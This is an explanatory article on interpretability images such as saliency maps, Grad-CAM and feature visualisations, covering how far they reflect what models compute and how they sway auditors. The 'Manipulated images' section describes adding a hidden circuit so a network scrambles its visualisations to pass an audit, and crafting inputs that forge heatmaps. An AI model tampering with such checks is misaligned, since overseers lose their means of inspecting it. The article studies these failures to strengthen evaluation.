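# Guarding Interpretability Research Against Evaluator Bias from Persuasive Visual Explanations

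## What explanation images are and how they are judged

An image classifier is a neural network that turns the pixels of a photograph into a score for each of several labels. It uses millions of numerical weights set by an automatic training process, and nobody can tell from reading the weights why one photograph scored high for "duck" and another did not. Interpretability researchers try to find out why, and they often present their results as pictures, such as a heatmap laid over the photograph. An explanation image is any picture offered as evidence of how a model works. An evaluator is anyone who judges the claim that comes with the picture, whether its author, a peer reviewer, an auditor or another AI model.

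Suppose a team has trained a classifier to distinguish land birds from water birds. In the training photographs, most water birds sit on water and most land birds sit among trees or grass, so a classifier could score well using the background alone. The team claims that the pixels showing the bird, not the background, determine its classifier's output, and offers as evidence twelve heatmaps, each highlighting a bird. A conservation agency wants to use the classifier to count water birds, and its auditor must accept or reject the claim. If the auditor accepts a false claim, the agency will count ducks on lawns as land birds. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) describes a real classifier with a similar flaw, which recognised boats by the presence of water and trains by the presence of rails.

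### Three kinds of image

A saliency map is a heatmap over one input that marks the parts said to have mattered most to the output. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, gave the basic recipe. Feed in the photograph $I$ and take the score $S_c$ for the label of interest, say "water bird". Then compute the derivative of that score with respect to every colour value of every pixel, using backpropagation, the same backward calculation that training relies on. For each pixel, keep the largest absolute value across the colour channels and draw it as brightness:

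$$M_{ij} = \max_k \left| \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I_{ijk}} \right|$$

A bright pixel is one where a small change would move the score a lot. In a linear model, the score is a weighted sum of the pixels, so the size of each weight measures that pixel's importance. A deep network is far from linear, so Simonyan and colleagues used a linear approximation of it around the one photograph. The map therefore shows only how the score responds to small changes to that photograph. Evaluators make a further inference when they conclude that the network relied on a bright region.

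Maps of single pixels tend to be noisy, and many researchers prefer a coarser method. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, moved the calculation from the pixels to the last convolutional layer, which holds a stack of small grids, or feature maps, each registering where in the picture some pattern occurs. Their method averages the gradient of the class score over each feature map $A^k$ to get one weight per map, adds up the weighted maps, and sets negative values to zero:

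$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

Here $y^c$ is the class score and $Z$ is the number of cells in a map. Software then stretches the result over the photograph. The grid had 14 by 14 cells in the networks Selvaraju and colleagues used, so each cell covers 16 by 16 pixels of a photograph 224 pixels wide. The twelve heatmaps in the invented example are Grad-CAM maps. At this resolution, a cell on the waterline covers both the duck's belly and the water under it.

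Both methods are still standard; the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) teaches them one after the other. But *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025) finds no consensus on what question a saliency map answers. Asking why a model chose "husky" is different from asking why it chose "husky" over "Shih Tzu", and heatmaps are seldom labeled with the question they address.

A feature visualisation is an image synthesised to activate a chosen unit of the network, such as a single neuron, as strongly as possible, so it relates to that unit and not to any photograph. The procedure in *Feature Visualization* (2017) starts from random noise, calculates how each pixel should change to raise the unit's activation, changes the pixels slightly in that direction, and repeats. Without further constraints, this produces high-frequency static. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*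 (2019) includes one such image, which a network labels "bell pepper" but in which a person can recognise nothing.

Researchers therefore constrain the search. They penalise sharp differences between neighbouring pixels, jitter and rotate the image between steps, or allow only images that a second, generative network can produce. These constraints account for some of what makes the picture legible. Using a generative network gives the most photographic results, but *Feature Visualization* concedes that it may then be unclear what came from the model under study and what came from the constraint.

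The simplest kind of explanation image is a grid of top-activating examples. To make one, researchers run a large collection of photographs through the network, record how strongly each one activates a chosen unit, and display the highest scorers. In recent work the unit is often a feature of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network trained to split a model's internal activity into many features. Its training rewards accurate reconstruction of the original activity and penalises using many features at once, so few are active at a time. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) build such grids from image patches and highlight the patches where the feature is active.

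A feature's apparent meaning depends on the image collection used to make its grid. Stevens and colleagues searched for a "Brazil" feature in DINOv2, a widely used vision model, and found one that fired on their pictures of Brazil, but its top examples from ImageNet, a standard photograph collection, were lamps. Even a consistent grid can leave the feature's meaning ambiguous. *From Activation to Intervention* (Gu, Beattie and colleagues, 2026) shows pairs of features with nearly identical top images and highlighted regions, where one feature tracks whether a pattern is present and the other tracks how dense it is.

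### Faithfulness and plausibility

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. An explanation can have either property without the other, though the literature often conflates them.

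Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, report a heatmap that looked absurd but was faithful. They examined a classifier, of a type older than deep networks, that did well at recognising horses in a standard set of 9,963 photographs. On some horse pictures the heatmap mostly highlighted the lower left corner, which contained no horse but did contain a source tag, a line of text that appeared on about a fifth of the horse pictures. When the researchers cut the tag out, the classifier's "horse" decision weakened significantly, while that of a neural network trained for the same task hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the classifier's answer changed from "car" to "horse". These edits confirmed that the heatmap had correctly shown what the classifier relied on.

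Faithful explanations can look even stranger. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) found networks that classified small photographs with at least 99% confidence when, on average, fewer than 5% of the pixels remained. People could see nothing meaningful in those pixels. An image of them alone correctly shows what is enough for the network to classify the photograph, but few evaluators would accept it as an explanation.

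*Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) gives an example of the reverse case in a sign-language classifier. Grad-CAM++ produced compact heatmaps that fit closely around the fingers, where a person would look, while plain Grad-CAM produced looser ones that covered the whole hand and some of the area around it. When the researchers restricted the input to the region marked by the Grad-CAM++ heatmaps, the classifier's confidence fell by 97.40% on average. It had been using surrounding context that those heatmaps left out. Some of the drop may come from the masking itself, since a mostly blank photograph is unlike ordinary training data. The ranking of the two methods, in which the sharper heatmaps were less faithful, is probably more reliable than the size of the drop.

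Jacovi and Goldberg argue that even a careful person cannot tell by looking whether an explanation is faithful, because anyone who understood the model well enough to check the explanation would not need it. They conclude that human ratings measure plausibility and should be left out of tests of faithfulness. *There is More to Attention* (2025) argues instead that plausibility should take precedence because heatmaps are meant for people, and it scores them by how closely they match where people look. In medical imaging, *Evaluating Explainability* (2025) counts a pneumonia heatmap as plausible if it marks the areas of the lung that a radiologist would expect. This measure is sensible if the aim is a display that clinicians can follow, but it is misleading in an audit because it would have counted the heatmap that exposed the source tag as implausible.

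Faithfulness is harder to measure. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) states that a model's decision process is not directly observable. Researchers therefore use proxies, which rest on different assumptions and can disagree. Selvaraju and colleagues covered patches of a photograph, measured how much the score changed, and compared the results with the heatmap. Grad-CAM's rank correlation with these occlusion results was 0.254, compared with 0.168 for an earlier method, guided backpropagation. This supports their statement that Grad-CAM is the more faithful of the two, but 0.254 is far below 1, the value for perfect agreement. The result fits Jacovi and Goldberg's proposal to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree.

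### Who does the judging

The first person to evaluate an explanation image is nearly always its author, who chose the method and layer, made the image, and usually started with a hypothesis. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) warn that an evocative graphic can make people feel strongly that they understand, whether or not it is faithful. They add that inspecting images by eye invites cherry-picking, deliberate or not, and can work like a Rorschach test, with researchers seeing what they expect to see. Their position paper argues for these claims but does not measure the effects.

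A peer reviewer typically reads the title and abstract first, then a caption stating what the image shows, and then looks at the image, which the authors selected. The reviewer's verdict affects what gets published and what other researchers build on. An auditor is in much the same position, but the claim comes from a party with a stake in its acceptance, and the auditor's verdict can decide whether a system goes into use. In the invented example, the auditor reads "looks at the bird" before opening the first heatmap.

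Reading an explanation image correctly can help improve a model. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses, and its heatmaps highlighted faces and hairstyles. In the training pictures, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. With a rebalanced training set, accuracy on test images rose from 82% to 90%. As an example of the harm a misleading explanation could do, Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who trusts a convincing but unfaithful explanation of a prediction about whether a defendant will reoffend.

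Knowledge of the subject is of limited help in judging an explanation image. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Plausible to Actionable* that the plausibility of explanations language models write about themselves depends on who is judging. A doctor, for example, may spot flawed reasoning behind terminology that impresses a layperson. The same presumably holds for images. But an ornithologist who approves of a heatmap centred on a duck's bill is drawing on knowledge of ducks, which leaves open how the network works.

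AI models now do some of this work, because one SAE can have tens of thousands of features, too many for people to review. A vision-language model commonly receives the top-activating images and writes a description of the feature, as *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) illustrates. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) adds a check, in which a language model receives only captions of sixteen patches per image. The model infers what the feature responds to from five strongly activating images, then predicts the activations on ten others, five strongly activating and five random. The score is the correlation between predicted and true activations.

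In a small survey, people did a similar task on two features, which most of them read as "branches" and "water". The AI model scored 0.66 and 0.88, while people averaged 0.51 and 0.63. Across 14 images, the AI's scores and the people's correlated at 0.62 (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.87), which is weak support for substituting one for the other.

Gu and colleagues set a harder task. They gave GPT-5.6-Terra, an OpenAI model, an explanation of a feature and asked it to choose which of two similar photographs activated that feature more, so guessing would be right half the time. For features of the vision model DINOv3, it was right 66.3% of the time when the explanation was a set of top-activating images of birds, and 73.0% when the explanation also included images that barely activated the feature. The researchers chose pairs that were easy to confuse, but the gain still suggests that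 a grid of top examples, the usual format, leaves out much of what an evaluator needs.

### The forensic comparison

A fingerprint examiner is trained to compare ambiguous marks from crime scenes with suspects' prints. The examiner may know whom the police suspect, or that the suspect has confessed, and seldom learns for certain who left the mark. Contextual bias is the effect that information other than the evidence, such as a colleague's opinion, has on a judgement. Forensic scientists have measured this bias and designed working procedures to guard against it.

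The auditor of the invented bird classifier is in a similar position. The heatmaps are blurry, the expected answer was in the covering letter, and if the agency never checks its counts by hand, the auditor will never learn whether accepting the claim was a mistake. Without that feedback, an evaluator can go through hundreds of heatmaps and become faster and more confident without becoming more accurate.

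The comparison is imperfect because a heatmap can be more or less faithful, whereas a mark either came from the suspect's finger or did not. The larger difference favours interpretability, since anyone with access to a network can experiment on it, while nobody can rerun a crime. The auditor could ask the team to paste the ducks onto lawns and see whether the labels change, much as Lapuschkin and colleagues did with the source tag. Stevens and colleagues likewise treat a Grad-CAM map as a hypothesis that still needs an experiment. But experiments take time and somebody has to ask for them, and an auditor who already finds twelve highlighted birds convincing has little reason to ask.

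## How a convincing explanation image can be wrong about the model

Twelve heatmaps that each highlight a bird could come from a classifier that relies on the bird, as the invented team claims. They could also come from a method that highlights the most prominent object in any photograph, from a careful choice of examples, or from tampering. Feature visualisations can mislead for a different reason: a network may process a synthesised image quite differently from a photograph.

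### Heatmaps that do not depend on the network

If a heatmap shows what a network has learned, erasing that learning should change the heatmap. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* using Inception v3, a network that classifies ImageNet photographs. They replaced its weights with random numbers in 17 steps, starting with the layers nearest the output, until no trained weights remained. At each step they redrew the heatmaps for the same photographs and measured how closely the new maps resembled the originals.

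Plain gradient maps changed, as they should. Guided backpropagation gave the same maps throughout. It runs the same backward calculation as a gradient map but discards negative values along the way, which makes the pictures more attractive. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map, also failed. A researcher using either method to look for faults in a trained network would have seen the same picture from an untrained one. Adebayo and colleagues report that Grad-CAM passes, although its maps stayed about as close to the originals as those of guided backpropagation on SSIM, one of their measures of image similarity.

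Results for integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the photograph, depended on how the researchers measured similarity. The junco remained recognisable after several rounds of randomisation, and the rank correlation between the old and new maps stayed high when the researchers ignored plus and minus signs. When they included the signs, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. An evaluator who sees only brightness would miss that change. The bird stays visible because the method multiplies its result by the pixel values. In a picture of a handwritten digit on a black background, the product is zero everywhere except on the digit, so the digit shows up whatever the network has learned.

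In a second experiment, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on images with shuffled labels, so a picture of a zero might be labelled "seven". The networks memorised more than 95% of the training images but did no better than chance on new ones. Grad-CAM's maps became more disconnected, but the guided backpropagation map of a handwritten zero still marked most of the digit as evidence for the label, although the network had learned nothing about what zeros look like.

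The maps that failed resemble the output of an edge detector, a classical tool that marks sharp changes in brightness. It involves no training and no network, yet the edges often fall where a person would expect a classifier to look. Adebayo and colleagues trace the resemblance to the structure of convolutional networks, using a tiny one as an example. A single 3-by-3 filter $w$ slides over the image $x$, negative results become zero, and the network adds up the rest to give an output $\ell$. The gradient at a pixel is then

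$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{k=-1}^{1}\sum_{m=-1}^{1} a_{i+k,\,j+m}\, w_{km}$$

where $a$ is 1 wherever the filter gives a positive result and 0 elsewhere. Across a uniform patch of sky, $a$ has the same value at every position, so the gradient does not vary. Along an edge the pattern of ones and zeros changes, and the gradient changes with it, even if the weights are random. Adebayo and colleagues only suggest that something similar happens in deeper networks. If it does, a duck on smooth water is in trouble as evidence, because the duck has most of the edges in the photograph and would stand out for any classifier.

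In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) disputed how much a failure on these tests shows. A handwritten digit is the only thing in its picture, so a map of an untrained network may highlight it, and so may a good map of a trained one. The two maps can therefore match even when the method is sound. To avoid this problem, Yona and Greenfeld built tasks in which the right answer depends on only part of the picture. In one task, each image placed an object from one group, such as an espresso, beside something from another group, such as a baboon, and the label always came from the first group. Guided backpropagation passed because it highlighted only the espresso for the trained network but both halves for an untrained one. Yona and Greenfeld accept that a useful heatmap has to depend on the model, but they argue that, with suitable tasks, the check may be so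 easy to pass that it can't separate good methods from bad ones.

Bad heatmaps can also pass the check, because it favours maps that change when the network is randomised, and random noise changes more than anything else. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, proved that uncorrelated noise achieves close to the best possible score on SSIM, which probably inflates the scores of plain gradient maps, since these are noisy. When they instead covered parts of photographs with blurred patches and recorded the effect on the network's output, guided backpropagation did substantially better than plain gradients. They also showed that randomising only the top of a network leaves much of its behaviour in place. If the lower layers do not respond to a patch of grass, the layers above them cannot respond to it either, so a faithful map should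 leave the grass dark both before and after randomisation.

*Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, still lists weight randomisation as a test of fidelity, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls it necessary but not sufficient. Given Binder and colleagues' findings, even "necessary" looks too strong when only the top layers are randomised. A safer, narrower conclusion is that a map is no evidence about what a network learned if it stays the same after all the network's weights are randomised, on photographs where training should matter.

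A heatmap's appearance is a poor guide to whether its method will pass a randomisation test. The heatmaps in *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) can look like the output of an edge detector, but they correlated at only 0.278 with maps from a fully randomised network. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) reports a rank correlation of about 1.00 for its SplitLRP method after the researchers randomised a network's last three layers. Given the objections above, this result is a reason to test SplitLRP further rather than reject it.

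Grad-CAM, the method in the invented example, can also highlight many of the same pixels for two different labels. Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *CASE*, tested this by keeping the network fixed and changing the label. For each photograph that a network classified correctly, they drew one heatmap for its first-choice label and one for its second choice, then compared the brightest 5% of pixels. Two unrelated maps would share about 5% of those pixels. They set a lenient standard that the typical overlap should be below 50%. Grad-CAM met it on only one of four networks, DenseNet-201, and failed there too when they took the heatmap from a later layer.

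The auditor could ask for a second heatmap of each duck, drawn for the label "land bird". If it also highlights the duck, the first map may have shown only where the most prominent object was. This would not prove the team wrong, because the same bill could count towards one label and against the other. The results in *CASE* have the same limit, since a network's top two labels are often for similar things that have to be identified from the same pixels. Williamson and colleagues also tested their own method, which removes from a label's gradient whatever it shares with the labels the network most often confuses with it. That method met the standard on all four networks, but on one of them, three older methods picked out pixels whose removal lowered the network's confidence more.

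### Unrepresentative examples

A heatmap can be faithful for one photograph but misleading about how the model treats others. Suppose the invented team's heatmaps centre on the bird in 80% of all photographs. If the team drew twelve photographs at random, all twelve heatmaps would centre on the bird with probability $0.8^{12}$, or about 7%, so seeing this in all twelve would suggest that the true rate is higher. But if the team picked its twelve from 500 photographs, it would have about 400 with heatmaps centred on the bird to choose from, and it could still fill all twelve places if the rate were much lower than 80%.

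Grids of top-activating examples involve selection even if nobody cherry-picks. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) lists the sentences that most strongly activated single neurons in the language model BERT. For neuron 221, the top sentences from Quora questions were about the meaning of songs, those from Wikipedia began with a date, and those from novels described a character taking something out of a coat, a pocket or a briefcase. Anyone who saw just one of these lists could have given the neuron a confident label. The vision feature that responded to pictures of Brazil in one collection and lamps in another looks like the same problem with photographs.

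To see how common this was, two annotators looked for patterns in lists of ten sentences, without knowing whether the sentences were top-activating or random. Both found a pattern for 80% of the 25 neurons tested, compared with 14% of the 29 random sets of sentences, so the top-activating sentences did have something in common. But they also both found a pattern for 82% of 33 random directions, which are arbitrary mixtures of neurons that nobody had reason to think meaningful.

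Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this to how BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences lie close together, so the ones furthest along any direction tend to be neighbours and resemble each other. Each text collection occupies its own region, so changing the collection changes the neighbours. The annotators may also have contributed, since some found nearly three times as many patterns per list as others. The researchers did find directions along which certain words became steadily more or less frequent in all four text collections, but a list of the top ten sentences is a bad way to find such directions.

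SAE features are supposed to be cleaner than neurons, but only some are. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) studied features of the open language model Llama 3.1 that another AI model had labelled. One feature, labelled "references to coffee", fired on both "coffee" and "coffin". When they suppressed it, Llama used words such as "casket" instead of "coffin" in a sentence about a funeral, which suggests that the feature tracked the letters "coff" rather than the drink. A different coffee feature, from an earlier layer, fired on coffee-related words in English, German and Japanese. The study presents individual examples, so it shows that labels can be wrong but not how often.

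A study can select its evidence at several stages. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) ranked features by how strongly their top 50 image patches activated them and kept the top 100 features. It then chose eight that were visually interpretable, such as features for landing gear and cockpits, and tested the effect of removing each one only on that feature's own top 50 patches. This is a reasonable way to show that such features exist, but it doesn't show how many of the network's features are like them or what the eight do on an ordinary patch.

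Choosing examples at random avoids part of the problem. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a version of a report that Anthropic first published in 2024, compared 100 randomly chosen SAE features of the model Claude 3 Sonnet with 100 randomly chosen neurons. The features were significantly more interpretable on average. Because both samples were random, the comparison supports a general claim about SAE features, which eight hand-picked examples could not do.

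### Synthesised images and ordinary photographs

Feature visualisation generates an image rather than selecting one from a dataset, so the result may look like nothing the network normally receives. Leavitt and Morcos repeat an example in which a neuron responds to white noise, which looks like television static. The single "optimal" image for that neuron may be a plain grey square, which poorly represents what activates it in practice.

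In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) looked for this kind of mismatch in Inception-V1, an image classifier. They used units in its last layer, where each unit stands for a known category. If a synthesised image captures what the "cat" unit responds to, it should activate much the same units throughout the network as a photograph of a cat does. They measured the rank correlation between the two sets of activations at every layer, scaled so that two photographs of the same category would score 1 and photographs of different categories would score 0.

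The synthesised images had similarity scores near 0 through the first two thirds of the network. In many of these layers, activations from cat photographs were about as dissimilar to those from the cat visualisation as to those from pizza photographs. Similarity rose only in the last third, but the same activations could have arisen there through different paths in the network.

Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualisations do not explain how networks process natural images, which is a strong claim to base on one network and one standard method. They grant that a visualisation may differ from a photograph in fine texture. But they found little agreement between the two in the middle layers, where they had expected it because earlier researchers had described units there that respond to parts of objects.

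They also proved a limit on what any such image can guarantee. Suppose an evaluator knows exactly which inputs give a unit's highest and lowest activations, $f_{\max}$ and $f_{\min}$, which is more than a feature visualisation reveals, and wants to predict the unit's activation on a new photograph. Guessing the midpoint can never be wrong by more than

$$\frac{f_{\max}-f_{\min}}{2}$$

No other rule guarantees a smaller error for neural networks in general, because for any rule there is a network with the same highest and lowest points on which the rule is wrong by at least this much. Better guarantees exist only for very simple functions, such as a straight line in one variable. This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show how often visualisations mislead about networks that people train in practice.

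Some newer methods keep the synthesised image closer to ordinary input. *VITAL* (2025) adjusts an image until its activations in the earlier layers are distributed like those of real photographs, instead of maximising one unit's activation. This may well bring the routes that synthesised and real images take through the network closer together. But the result still looks natural partly because of the procedure, as with older constraints on the search.

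### Manipulated images

A company could also deliberately tamper with its model to pass an audit, and Geirhos and colleagues showed that this is feasible. They added a small circuit to Inception-V1 that distinguishes photographs from synthesised images. The network behaves almost exactly as before on photographs, but during feature visualisation the circuit substitutes the response of an unrelated unit or a fixed picture such as the Mona Lisa. When they scrambled the visualisations of the whole last layer this way, accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. With a second technique, they made all 512 units in one layer of another network produce nearly identical visualisations, with no loss of accuracy.

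Heatmaps can be falsified by altering the input photograph, without changing the network. In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) searched for alterations that people can hardly see and that keep the network's output almost constant while turning the heatmap into one of the researchers' choosing. They gave a photograph of a dog the heatmap of a cat. In another case, they turned the heatmap into a line of text stating that it had been manipulated. The attack worked on six heatmap methods, not including Grad-CAM, and gave comparable results on four networks.

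Their explanation is geometric. Picture all the images that receive the same score from the network as a surface. The gradient at any point is perpendicular to that surface. Where the surface bends sharply, a small step along it leaves the score unchanged but swings the gradient round, and the heatmap changes with it. For a smoothed version of the network, they prove that the heatmaps $h$ at two nearby points $p$ and $p_0$ on the surface satisfy

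$$\lVert h(p)-h(p_0)\rVert \le |\lambda_{\max}|\, d_g(p,p_0)$$

where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the sharpest curvature in the neighbourhood and $d_g$ is the distance along the surface. More smoothing means less curvature and a tighter limit. When Dombrowski and colleagues computed heatmaps from a sufficiently smoothed network, they recovered the original, unmanipulated ones. An attacker who knows about the smoothing can aim at the smoothed method directly, but with much less success.

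Ordinary research choices can also change an explanation while performance stays about the same. *Data geometry preserves prediction but reshapes explanation* (2026) compares classifiers built on different measures of distance between data points, and warns that their explanations may not be interchangeable even when the classifiers perform similarly. In the DenseNet-201 result above, the choice of layer within a single network determined whether Grad-CAM distinguished between labels. Suppose the invented team tried three methods on four layers and kept the combination that highlighted the birds best. The team would have falsified nothing and might sincerely believe its claim, but the auditor would be looking at pictures chosen because they looked right.

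### How much a convincing image proves

Leavitt and Morcos argue that researchers miss such faults because nobody can picture a space with thousands of dimensions. People fall back on intuitions from two or three dimensions, which can fail badly. For example, most of a bell curve lies near its centre in one dimension, but in a thousand dimensions most of it lies in a thin shell away from the centre, like a soap bubble. An image replaces such a space with something familiar. The evaluator's feeling of understanding comes from the image, so it isn't evidence that the image is faithful to the model.

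Leavitt and Morcos think heatmaps are especially misleading. Gradient methods emphasise edges, which also draw people's attention, so the maps tend to match what people expect for reasons unrelated to the network. Researchers who are already satisfied by a picture then have less reason to check the method behind it. Leavitt and Morcos want researchers to test falsifiable hypotheses instead.

Their argument can be put in numbers. Suppose that faithful images look convincing 90% of the time and unfaithful ones 80% of the time, and that before looking, the auditor gives the team's heatmaps a 50% chance of being faithful. These figures are invented. By Bayes' rule, the probability after seeing a convincing image is

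$$P(\text{faithful}\mid\text{convincing})=\frac{0.9\times0.5}{0.9\times0.5+0.8\times0.5}\approx0.53$$

The auditor has learned almost nothing, because nearly all faithful images are convincing and so are most unfaithful ones. Seeing a convincing image multiplies the odds that it is faithful by the likelihood ratio, which here is $0.9/0.8=1.125$. A check that faithful images passed 90% of the time and unfaithful ones 20% of the time would have a ratio of 4.5, and passing it would raise the probability that an image is faithful from 50% to 82%.

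Twelve convincing heatmaps from one method applied to one network may be little better evidence than one. If the method highlights prominent objects regardless of the network, it will do so in all twelve, and the last eleven will add very little to the first. If the twelve were independent, they would instead raise the odds by a factor of $1.125^{12}$, or about 4.1, and the probability would reach 80%.

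With the same figures, an unconvincing image is stronger evidence about faithfulness than a convincing one. Unfaithful images look unconvincing twice as often as faithful ones, so an unconvincing look lowers the probability that an image is faithful from 50% to 33%. Such an image can still be faithful, as was the odd-looking heatmap that exposed the source tag on the horse photographs.

The BERT experiment provides measured rates, though from small samples and for lists of sentences rather than images. Annotators agreed on a pattern for 80% of neurons and 82% of random directions, a ratio of about 0.98, so finding a pattern was no evidence that a neuron was more meaningful than an arbitrary direction. The rate for random sentences was 14%, which gives a ratio of about 5.8, so finding a pattern was good evidence only that the sentences were not a random draw.

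Explanation images are more useful for forming a hypothesis than for confirming one, because a hypothesis only has to be worth testing. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualisation for exploration, not confirmation, and combining it with dataset examples. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) combines the two to study an SAE feature in an image generator. The generator builds up a picture in many steps, and the feature was most active at three points. At two of them, both the synthesised images and the dataset examples showed human figures. At the third, the synthesised images were plain and showed no human figures. The agreement at the first two points is stronger evidence than either set of images alone, since the two methods go wrong in different ways, but the mismatch at the third is a reason not to call the feature a "human figure" detector without more work.

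*Probing the Probes* (2025) comes closest to the auditor's problem. It studies concept vectors, which are directions in a network's internal activity meant to represent things such as boats or horses. The researchers obtained these vectors in two ways, one of which used outlines of the objects, and synthesised an image for each vector. Images from the outline-based method showed less water with the boats and less grass with the horses, which suggested that the other vectors had partly picked up the background. If a synthesised "water bird" were mostly water, the auditor would have good reason to ask for the images of ducks on lawns.

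## How much explanation images sway the people who judge them

Suppose the auditor in the invented example accepts the team's claim too readily after seeing the heatmaps. The heatmaps could have made the auditor trust the classifier more, whatever it relies on. They could have made the auditor believe the explanation that the bird, not the background, determines the output. Or they could have made the classifier's errors harder to notice. Researchers often call all three effects "trust", but one can change without the others. For example, an auditor can dismiss a heatmap as nonsense and still rely on the classifier because its labels look right.

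### Trust in the model

Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020), in *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, ran a randomised trial with 1,058 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people to do small tasks. The workers guessed people's ages from photographs. Some saw only the photograph, some also saw a neural network's guess, and some saw the guess and a heatmap. The guesses all came from the same network, but the heatmaps differed. One group saw that network's real heatmaps, which mostly marked the eyes and lines on the face. Another group saw heatmaps from a different network, trained on photographs whose backgrounds the researchers had darkened or brightened according to the person's age. Those heatmaps often marked the background as well as the face. A third group saw random blobs near the edge of the picture.

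Chu and colleagues measured trust by how close a worker's guess came to the network's. None of the heatmaps, including the random blobs, changed this significantly compared with showing the network's guess alone, even when that guess was poor. Seeing the network's guess reduced workers' average error from 10.0 years to 8.4. When they also saw a heatmap, the average error was between 8.0 and 8.7 years. Giving the network a name, Pat, and a robot icon worked as well as showing real heatmaps (8.0 years).

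This is the best evidence that heatmaps may do little to change trust, but it does not rule out an effect. Given the confidence intervals, real heatmaps could have moved guesses up to 1.08 years closer to the network's, and random ones could have moved them up to 1.48 years further away. Either shift would be 30 to 40% of the average gap. The workers also had good reason to ignore a bad heatmap, because they knew from the instructions how accurate the network was. An auditor who has to judge the explanation itself can't ignore it so easily.

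Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020) found in *How do I fool you?* that explanations made a large difference to trust, although they tested lists of if-then rules rather than images. They asked 47 law students, all at least somewhat familiar with bail decisions, which of 37 facts about a defendant a model should use to predict whether the defendant would flee or reoffend. All the students said it should not use race or gender, and they most wanted it to use previous time in jail and missed court dates. Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a model that used race and gender but not jail time or missed court dates, and asked 41 of the students whether they would trust it enough to deploy it.

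Of the students who saw the model's actual rules, 9.1% said yes, as did 10% of those who saw an explanation that mentioned race and gender. The figure was 70% when the explanation left out race and gender, and 88% when it also mentioned jail time and missed court dates. Each percentage comes from only about ten people, but a gap this wide is hard to attribute to chance.

The misleading explanations were accurate in one sense, since they predicted the model's output for at least 97% of defendants. Lakkaraju and Bastani call this fidelity, and it is a weaker property than faithfulness. They show why with a simple case. Let two features $x_1$ and $x_2$ always have the same value, let the model $B$ use only $x_2$, and let the explanation $E$ mention only $x_1$:

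$$B(x)=\mathbb{1}[x_2\ge 0],\qquad E(x)=\mathbb{1}[x_1\ge 0],\qquad \Pr[E(x)\neq B(x)]=0$$

The explanation matches the model every time but names the wrong feature. The auditor faces the same problem if every duck in the test photographs sits on water, because "it relies on the bird" then predicts the labels exactly as well as "it relies on the water".

The law students reacted sensibly to the explanation they saw. When it was accurate about race and gender, nearly all of them rejected the model, so a good explanation can prevent misplaced trust. Another six students could query the model from different angles, for example by asking how it treated defendants of different races, and only one of them trusted it.

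Explanations can raise trust in a bad model even when they contain no false statements. Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, tested this with a model that predicts that Black men will fail the bar exam and all other law graduates will pass. The model is right 93.7% of the time because most candidates pass. Predicting that everyone will pass would be more accurate, at 94.8%.

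The 83 participants, recruited online, each judged whether eight candidates would pass. One group saw the candidate's profile, the model's prediction and a note on who had developed the model. A second group also saw accuracy statistics. A third saw all of this plus charts of the candidate's scores and short profiles of similar candidates. The third group agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% for the others. It also rated its trust in the model at 25.3 on average, compared with 16.8 in the first group.

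Correll and colleagues call such material trust junk, a term they take from earlier work on data visualisation. Their result is good evidence that more detail can raise trust, but it doesn't isolate the effect of pictures, because the groups differed in both the amount of information they had and how it looked. Some of the extra information was also useful for the task, since the profiles of similar candidates included their real exam results, which a participant could reasonably have used to guess that someone would pass. This may explain part of the rise in agreement, but it explains the rise in trust ratings less easily.

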